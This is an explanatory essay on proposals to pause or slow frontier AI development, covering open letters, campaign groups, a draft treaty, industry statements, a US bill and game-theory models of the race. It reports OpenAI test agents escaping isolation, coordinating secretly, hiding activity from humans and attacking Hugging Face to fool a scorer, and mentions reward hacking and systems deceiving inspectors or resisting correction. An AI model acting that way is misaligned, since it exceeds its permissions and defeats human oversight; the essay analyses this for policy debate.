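# Pausing advanced AI development: a strategy in its own right or a signal of concern

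## What calls for a pause have asked for since 2023

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to making the most capable AI models more capable, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Researchers and campaigners began calling for one in large numbers in March 2023, when the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Tens of thousands of members of the public have since joined them, and many of the people who build the models did so in 2026. The demands have also changed, and some later ones would not immediately stop anything if a government granted them. Journalists have sometimes reported these as calls for a pause too.

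### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers feed vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. As the data passes through, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. Further training turns the model into something people can use, such as an assistant or an agent that works through long tasks on a computer. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP).

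The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says that models used to improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, but since early 2025 more of the gains have come from later training and from extra compute at the time of use. A rule that forbade only very large pretraining runs would therefore miss much of what now makes models better.

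Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. It is difficult because nobody writes the behaviour by hand. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and no one can adjust them directly to give the model a chosen goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants superintelligence banned for now.) Developers can reward the behaviour they want and hope that the model also learns the right goal. Sometimes it learns to get the reward by cheating instead, which researchers call reward hacking.

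The other idea behind the recent calls is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe its full form as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. They wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. But by May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. One worry is that people may not be able to check systems as fast as other systems can build them. Another is that small misalignments in one model could compound as it builds the next.

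### Kinds of pause

People who call for "a pause" may want very different things, so it helps to ask what each call would stop, for how long, who would have to comply and what would end the pause.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | Who must comply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of models above a named level | A stated period, such as six months | Every developer able to train such models | The calendar |
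| Pause until safety is shown | Training of models above a named level | Open-ended | All countries, by treaty | Knowledge of how to build safely, plus democratic control |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI far beyond the best humans | No end date, possibly decades | In practice, every country that could build it | Scientific consensus and public consent |
| Pacing | Nothing permanently; capabilities grow more slowly | As long as safety work needs to catch up | Frontier companies, then other governments | Safeguards that keep up with capabilities |
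| Preparing the option | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Governments and companies that would build the tools | A later decision to use the tools or leave them |

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. A "simple pause" just asks companies to stop for six months, or perhaps somewhat longer. A "surgical pause" should come right before dangerous AI, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and should last almost as long as the cautious developers' lead over their rivals. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause would last 1.9999 years, Alexander says half-jokingly. One leading company could in theory do this alone by using up its own lead. Alexander concedes that nobody may know when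 dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is.

A "regulatory pause" lasts until governments have set up an agency that inspects frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration inspects medicines. A "total stop" is for people who think such an agency would fail, because an advanced system might deceive its inspectors or do damage from inside the test itself. So the choice between these two policies depends largely on a forecast about whether inspection will work. David Manheim, who argued for the regulatory version, came away from the debate thinking that most of the disagreement was of this sort, about predictions and hardly about values. (Alexander's remaining category is no pause at all.)

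These categories fit policy papers better than they fit campaigners. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, told Alexander that his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one relied too much on the opponents' framing. She wrote that most people campaigning for a pause want a long one, during which alignment research might work, or regulation might arrive, or people could at least go on living if alignment turns out to be impossible.

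### From six months to a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, gave the debate its vocabulary with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Work on existing systems would continue. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

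The letter sets two standards that do not fit together very well. It asks for a six-month pause, but it also says that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and a fixed period cannot guarantee that confidence. Someone could sign with either standard in mind. Alexander reports that many participants in the 2023 debate had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one who would defend a plain six-month pause, because the signers had meant to support various stronger or subtler positions related to it.

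Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the strongest of those positions within a week. In TIME on 29 March, he argued for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, kept the GPT-4 threshold but dropped the time limit. Its proposal would halt training of more powerful systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The group wants all UN member states to sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve new training runs. It wants individual countries, above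 all the United States, to start now, but does not expect any of them to sustain a pause alone for long. If alignment proves unsolvable, PauseAI says nobody should ever train such systems.

In October 2025 the target moved from the next model to superintelligence, a more distant prospect. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Early signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number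 of signatories later reached 71,390.

Part of that breadth surely comes from what the sentence leaves out. It sets no compute threshold, names no enforcer, lists no forbidden work and does not affect any model now in use. Scher and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a draft agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricts research into better algorithms, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI, but new training would have to stay below a scale that developers have already passed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. The agreement would stop work well short of superintelligence to leave a safety margin, and a signatory who pictured a ban on a distant future machine might be surprised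 by how much of the present industry it covers.

### The calls from inside the companies

In its post of 4 June 2026, Anthropic asked for less than any of these. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They said Anthropic expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of these arrangements existed. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported the next day that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Scientific American more accurately summarized the post as saying that frontier companies should be ready to slow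 down.

The debate changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises, some of them impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of that evaluation group and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, drew on records of the incident. It reports that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, it described models going after the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how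 the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That motive is less certain than the break-in, because the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the effort had not improved the agents' scores, called the episode a "warning shot", and listed pacing capabilities among the things the company might have to do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this might be the last such warning anyone gets.

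Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...", but did not ask for a slowdown. In Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026), Evelyn Ann-Marie Dom linked the statement to the models that had escaped, but the statement does not mention Hugging Face. Its stated reason is that companies may be close to automating AI research while competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone. Some signatories wanted more than they had jointly requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI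 wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI ...", because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model and have outsiders confirm that they had done so, under a plan that ranges from inspectors inside the companies to coordination between governments. He also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is close to Alexander's surgical argument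 about timing, applied to a slowdown. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) dates the call to Saturday 12 September. By Sunday evening, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly supported it.

According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei suggested on 30 November that Congress consider a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Unlike the 2023 letter's proposal for a single halt to training across the industry from a given date, this pause would recur with every new model and would restrict how the company uses the model after training it. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans,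 with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

Leaders of AI companies have begun to talk about slowing down, but mostly to describe measures milder than a halt, while campaigners still ask for a halt. Whether campaigners should keep doing so depends on whether a pause is a plan that governments could carry out, a mistake that would leave the world less safe, or a demand that is useful mainly for what it communicates.

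## The case that a pause would buy needed time

Those who want the halt itself include PauseAI's protesters, the staff of MIRI and Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator. They disagree about what exactly should stop and which government should move first, but nearly all of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control them.
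2. If people lose control of a sufficiently capable system once, they may never get it back.
3. Researchers and governments need time to prepare, and competition between developers keeps them from getting it.
4. Halting development is the surest way to get that time.

The most important claim in this case is that losing control of AI even once could leave no survivors. Many industries have grown faster than anyone could regulate them, and competing companies have often skimped on safety. Governments have mostly responded by writing rules after the first accidents, which works as long as people survive those accidents. Some security experts seem to expect this approach to keep working. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) that they think the AI incidents so far call for tighter oversight but don't justify panic.

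Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but oppose a pause. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's alarmed description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which had knowingly sacrificed themselves for shared goals. A day later, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that Patel opposed the pause, asking "Pause to do what?" and arguing that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely.

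### Control lags behind capability

The best evidence for the lag comes from people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, saw no viable scientific plan for the risks of recursively self-improving AI.

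The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That makes it a little easier to believe staff who admit that the company has no plan. But the blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the 10% is a belief rather than a measurement. Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low and worries instead about systems that nobody has built yet.

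MIRI's research scientists go further and expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He says a slightly weaker version of his view, "at least a 10% chance", is now mainstream among AI researchers. The two views can still lead to the same decision on a pause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can both think it worth giving up some years of AI progress to reduce that risk, provided that a pause would reduce it.

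### Why one failure could be final

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument from irreversibility at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. With superintelligence, they have to develop their methods on systems too weak to overpower anyone, and those methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Good behaviour in the weak system is poor evidence about the strong one, because a model that would gain nothing by rebelling may behave well whatever its goals are. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can fly out to repair, though a superintelligence might also resist correction.

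This depends on a fairly sharp line between failures that people can recover from and failures they can't. If capabilities and accidents both grow gradually, developers will get a lot of practice on partial disasters first. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with either view. People regained control, investigated and published what they found, which is how people are supposed to learn from accidents. But Sanders quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". He adds that none of the agents told a human what was happening.

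### Time that competition takes away

Coxon said that people at Anthropic "are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He did not accuse his colleagues of failing to understand the danger. PauseAI says countries are in a similar position, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A country that builds advanced AI keeps much of the benefit, while the whole world shares the risk. Each country therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped.

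Anthropic's safety charter used to include a promise to halt development if the company could not control its models' risks. The Straits Times reports that the company removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Advocates of a halt can accept that reasoning. If even a company that worries about safety cannot keep such a promise without losing ground to rivals, somebody outside the industry has to make the rule and apply it to everyone.

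ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written with ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, describes two pieces of news from that August. OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its systems, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assigned such ratings. However, companies can pause briefly without being forced to. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks the same month and resumed under tighter controls.

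Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, offers one answer to Patel's question about what a pause would be for. He told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems that come with it. Those problems include loss of control, governments having too little time to make policy, and a few companies or countries gaining too much power. His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. That supports the need for time, but someone can want slower development without wanting a pause.

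PauseAI wants researchers to use the time to work on alignment. It would let an agency approve some training runs so that researchers could keep learning from larger models. If they still could not find a way to make AI safe, the group suggests that people could try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies.

### Why PauseAI wants no end date

*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains PauseAI's choice of an open-ended pause, mostly by replying to objections. PauseAI answers the objection that a pause would be too short by saying it never asked for six months. Under its proposal, development would resume only after a broad consensus that it was safe.

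The objection that a pause could last too long is harder to answer. PauseAI takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was among the first to warn about AI but worries that fear of it could eventually make all AI development taboo. People would then never get its benefits, which might include help against other threats to human survival. PauseAI answers that it would restrict only the largest general models and that everyone should know in advance under what conditions development may resume. But it gives two different conditions, one that there is a broad consensus on safety and the other that "provably safe AI" has become possible. Researchers might conceivably reach a consensus in a few years, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so a pause that waited for proof could become the permanent taboo that Bostrom fears.

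A pause might also favour reckless developers. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all worried about AI risk, and many less careful companies could catch up while theirs paused. PauseAI concedes that this would be a fair objection to a pause with an end date. But it thinks that if nobody may resume until people can build AI safely, the companies that have caught up should not end up building unsafe systems.

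This reply works only if the pause lasts that long and covers everyone. PauseAI admits that it probably won't get exactly what it asks for, because it expects politicians to compromise. It also says that a bad compromise, such as a pause in one country or a treaty that nobody properly enforces, might be worse than no pause. It plans to guard against this by being consistent and clear about what it wants, which seems unlikely to be enough. The group is more hopeful in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, where it argues that a movement for a global pause is achievable and "even probably decisive". A movement that strong could perhaps insist on a better treaty, though politicians would still write the details.

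### Stopping before the danger is proven

Scott Alexander's "surgical pause" would make the best use of the time if somebody could recognise when to begin it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could, writing in TIME in 2023 that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that a lab could conceivably cross one without noticing. PauseAI borrows Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, one should do what would be best if it were the earliest possible. On its own, the rule is too cautious because it ignores the downsides of acting early. PauseAI accepts that these downsides matter but judges that the chance of a catastrophe soon is large enough to outweigh them.

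Politics is also slow. PauseAI points out that many years could pass between the first protests and a treaty in force, and that the industry would have more and more money to spend on lobbying in the meantime. MIRI suggests doing part of the work now. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canada's parliament that countries needed the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict AI development, even though they did not yet have the political will to use it (transcript on openparliament.ca). MIRI calls this ability an off-switch. In the *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI's staff hope it will attract more support than a full ban because it would also help with smaller accidents. They add that it can prevent extinction only if it reaches far enough and somebody uses it in time.

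Imperfect enforcement is another reason to stop early. If governments knew exactly how much compute produced a dangerous model and set the limit there, one violation or one better algorithm would be enough for someone to build such a model. PauseAI notes that changes in training data, training methods and how people run a model can all make smaller models more capable. Its proposal therefore includes a capability limit, although the group admits that predicting a model's abilities before training is hard.

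AI that can do research would leave even less time to react to a warning. Coxon told CNN that the idea of using AI to "make itself more intelligent" scared him more than anything current models can do. If a year's progress took a month, a legislature that needed a year to respond would be regulating systems that developers had long since replaced. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) therefore wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

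In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. The comparison does not quite fit, because the restaurant's customers are already ill, and Sanders wants Congress to act before the worst harm happens. Medicines are a closer parallel, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

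Stopping early hinders safety research, and Amodei objected to a slowdown in 2023 for that reason. His objection is weaker now that he considers the models of 2026 capable enough to justify slowing down.

### What to stop, and who goes first

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* asks governments to prohibit superintelligence but leaves other frontier training alone, whereas PauseAI would cap training at the level of GPT-4. ControlAI's demand is easier to support because nobody's job or business depends on a superintelligence yet, but it is harder to turn into a rule because developers cannot reliably tell in advance whether a training run will produce something that can overpower humanity. With a safety margin like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, ControlAI's ban might be much closer to PauseAI's pause.

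In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best of them, and a strict regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

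The bill's pause would last until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). This is close to Alexander's "regulatory pause", and it could end before alignment is solved, which PauseAI would not accept. Several current AI company employees nevertheless endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

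In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the worry that banning advanced AI development would give governments too much power. They argue that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that restricting one more line of research might matter a lot to the AI industry but would hardly change what governments can do.

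Coxon is much less specific. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. That is slightly unfair, because paddo quotes a post in which he said that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But "may" is tentative, and he also spoke of government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His statements are better evidence of the danger and the race than of the need for a halt.

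Advocates also disagree about whether one country should go first. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sanders started with the companies, asking Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in August 2026 to pause. He quoted their own safety pledges and warned that the Senate would otherwise act. His bill would bind the United States straight away and commit it to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that the UK also start with a ban at home and then seek a coalition of states. PauseAI thinks even California should start by itself, but warns that if one country remains stopped while others carry on, a less cooperative government may be the first to build AI that matches people at most tasks.

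Miotti puts more emphasis on the treaty, partly because he is more optimistic about what governments want. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti (2025), in *THE AI BAN WE NEED*, cited the rescue of the ozone layer as a case of countries quickly uniting against a shared threat. If he is right, the main job is to make governments understand the danger. PauseAI sees a prisoner's dilemma in which many governments would keep going even if they understood it, so the group wants economic sanctions against countries that break the treaty and, in extreme cases, military force. Both could be partly right, because no government gains from an AI that nobody can control, but each may gain from getting closer to one than its rivals, and none knows exactly where it would have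 to stop.

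## The case that a pause is infeasible or harmful

Opponents of a pause often claim both that nobody could get all the necessary parties to stop and that stopping would do more harm than good. These claims need different evidence. A working treaty between the United States and China would refute the first, but it wouldn't show whether the treaty was a good idea. The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made both claims and said that either would be enough for her to oppose a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also made both, calling pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same paragraph in which he asked for a slowdown.

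### The race as a game

The claim that a pause is infeasible mostly rests on competition, which a simple game can represent. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. Suppose these numbers show how much a player values each outcome:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

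Suppose two players each choose whether to pause or race. A shared pause is worth 4 to each player, racing while the other pauses is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and pausing while the other races is worth 0. Racing alone is worth less than a shared pause because the player might lose control of what it builds. If the chance that the other player pauses is p, then pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better only when p is more than two-thirds. A player who thinks the other has a 50% chance of pausing should race, even though both would be better off if both paused.

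Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they hunt alone. It has two stable outcomes, a pause and a race, because neither player gains by being the only one to depart from the outcome both expect.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, being the only one with advanced AI is better than a shared pause. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the other player pauses, and this is more than the 4p from pausing for any p. Both players race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a player who is certain that the other will pause still does better by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

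Many people on both sides of the debate think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, including PauseAI, which wants sanctions for that reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to both companies and countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two writers who think racing is the better strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, because a country that fell months behind might stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to the AI race. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the pessimists' own view, building superintelligence is the same as "firing" it, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that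 racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the think tank RAND, Root (2026) modelled the race between the United States and China. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotaged the other. Because Root started from a prisoner's dilemma, the result cannot show that the real race is one.

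The other camp thinks the race is closer to a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, then a race to build it increases the risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a numerical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing anyway, getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify that increase.

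The philosophy teacher's post calculates how likely loss of control must be for the race to become a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if it escapes, and q the chance that it does. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets zero. A country that races alone gets (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is worse than zero once q is greater than W/(W + D). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain from winning, this threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if the loss and the gain are equally large.

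This improves the prospects of a treaty less than it might seem to, because just above the threshold a shared pause is stable only if each side is nearly certain that the other will pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, as the post assumes, then a country that puts the risk of disaster at 11% should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be only about 44% sure. The post concedes that "the hard part is verification and assurance", and whether inspectors could provide that assurance is a separate problem. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces that its rival will obviously race gives the rival a good reason to do so.

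Both games also assume that the players want the shared pause. A government that sees no real danger in AI may prefer a race to a pause even when its rival is willing to stop. Carlsmith thinks this could make the real situation worse than either game. In 2023 Belrose similarly doubted that anyone could persuade every government that alignment was as hard as the pessimists believed. As of late 2026 the US government, one of those that matter most, is unpersuaded, at least in public. On 14 September President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and dismissed AI's dangers as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

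### Opponents who doubt the danger

Huang agreed with the president that nobody should stop the industry. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). These statements are compatible if he means that each lab should decide for itself. At another conference that week, he advised companies to "run as fast as you can" and hold back products until they know they are safe, without new regulations (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

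*젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화* (Hwang, 2026) gives Huang's reasons in more detail. Huang thinks numerical estimates of the chance of extinction have too little science behind them, and he pointed out that AI had not replaced radiologists as quickly as forecasters expected. He would take a loss of control inside a lab seriously, but as the kind of engineering problem that arises when a research lab starts running large products. He thinks the lab should find the cause and improve its processes and monitoring. He is also not alarmed by the use of AI to speed up AI research, because companies test their models before releasing them.

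Huang is right that the probabilities are guesses, but his own estimate of zero is also a guess. His advice about releases also doesn't cover the incident that started much of the 2026 debate. The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a company that followed his advice perfectly could have had the same accident.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, mostly responded with mockery. He wrote that Amodei had claimed in 2019 that GPT-2, an early and very weak language model, was too dangerous to release openly, and that everyone should make fun of such people now. A false alarm is a reason to trust the person who raised it a little less, but it is not much evidence about models that can do far more than GPT-2 could.

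People who see almost no danger in advanced AI see drawbacks to a pause and hardly any benefits. Carlsmith suggests asking them what they would think of a pause if they changed their minds about the danger. The objections that are harder to answer come from people who already take the danger seriously.

### Belrose's argument and how it has aged

In her essay for the 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised, Belrose asked readers to judge the pause that governments would actually adopt, rather than the one readers would impose on the world by magic. She expected the real pause to cover some Western countries, leave out others, and restrict AI training but not the development of better chips.

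Much of her essay describes what she expects to happen next. Illegal labs would spring up in the pausing countries, rent computers abroad, and care less about safety than the legal ones. The least cautious researchers would work for labs elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would court AI investment. Legal labs would look for loopholes, such as building a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently. Safety researchers would have to wait for officials to approve their experiments. Lifting the pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Eventually the other countries would start to catch up and force a hurried end to the pause. Developers would then suddenly be free to use all the better hardware developed in the meantime.

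She feared that sudden jump most because she thought almost all the catastrophic risk came from AI improving too abruptly for people to notice and fix mistakes. She expected progress without a pause to be gradual, with each generation of well-tested models helping researchers align the next.

Several of her premises now look weaker:

- She thought a pause would confine researchers to models like GPT-4, which developers could "already align pretty well". A pause that began now would leave them with much stronger models, which Amodei calls an almost endless gold mine for alignment research.
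- She expected diminishing returns to compute to keep progress gradual. Amodei reports that it has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. That is not yet the leap by a single system that she feared, but it makes gradual progress a less safe assumption.
- She argued that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, is almost impossible to trick and would probably remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the model to earn good feedback. Some kinds of deception do help, though. The Hugging Face agents wanted to fool the scorer, and a training process that pays for high scores can reward exactly that.

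The attack does not prove that training produces AIs that secretly plot murder, and Belrose might reply that developers should just reward better behavior. But in 2023 she could argue that alignment was going well and that a pause would interrupt that progress. That argument is much harder to make now that Anthropic's head of alignment science admits to having no plan for superintelligence.

Even if she was wrong about how easy alignment is, her political predictions that a pause would push work abroad and end at a bad moment could still be right. Other opponents have continued to make these arguments. In 2025 Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a moratorium would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes this line before arguing that states might want a pause for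 selfish reasons.

### A burden on careful developers

PauseAI admits that a pause could let careless developers catch up with careful ones. This objection is strongest against a voluntary pause, because the developers who worry most about safety are the most likely to observe it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a similar reason for not stopping alone in June, saying that it would change who was leading without creating the wider deliberation the company thought necessary.

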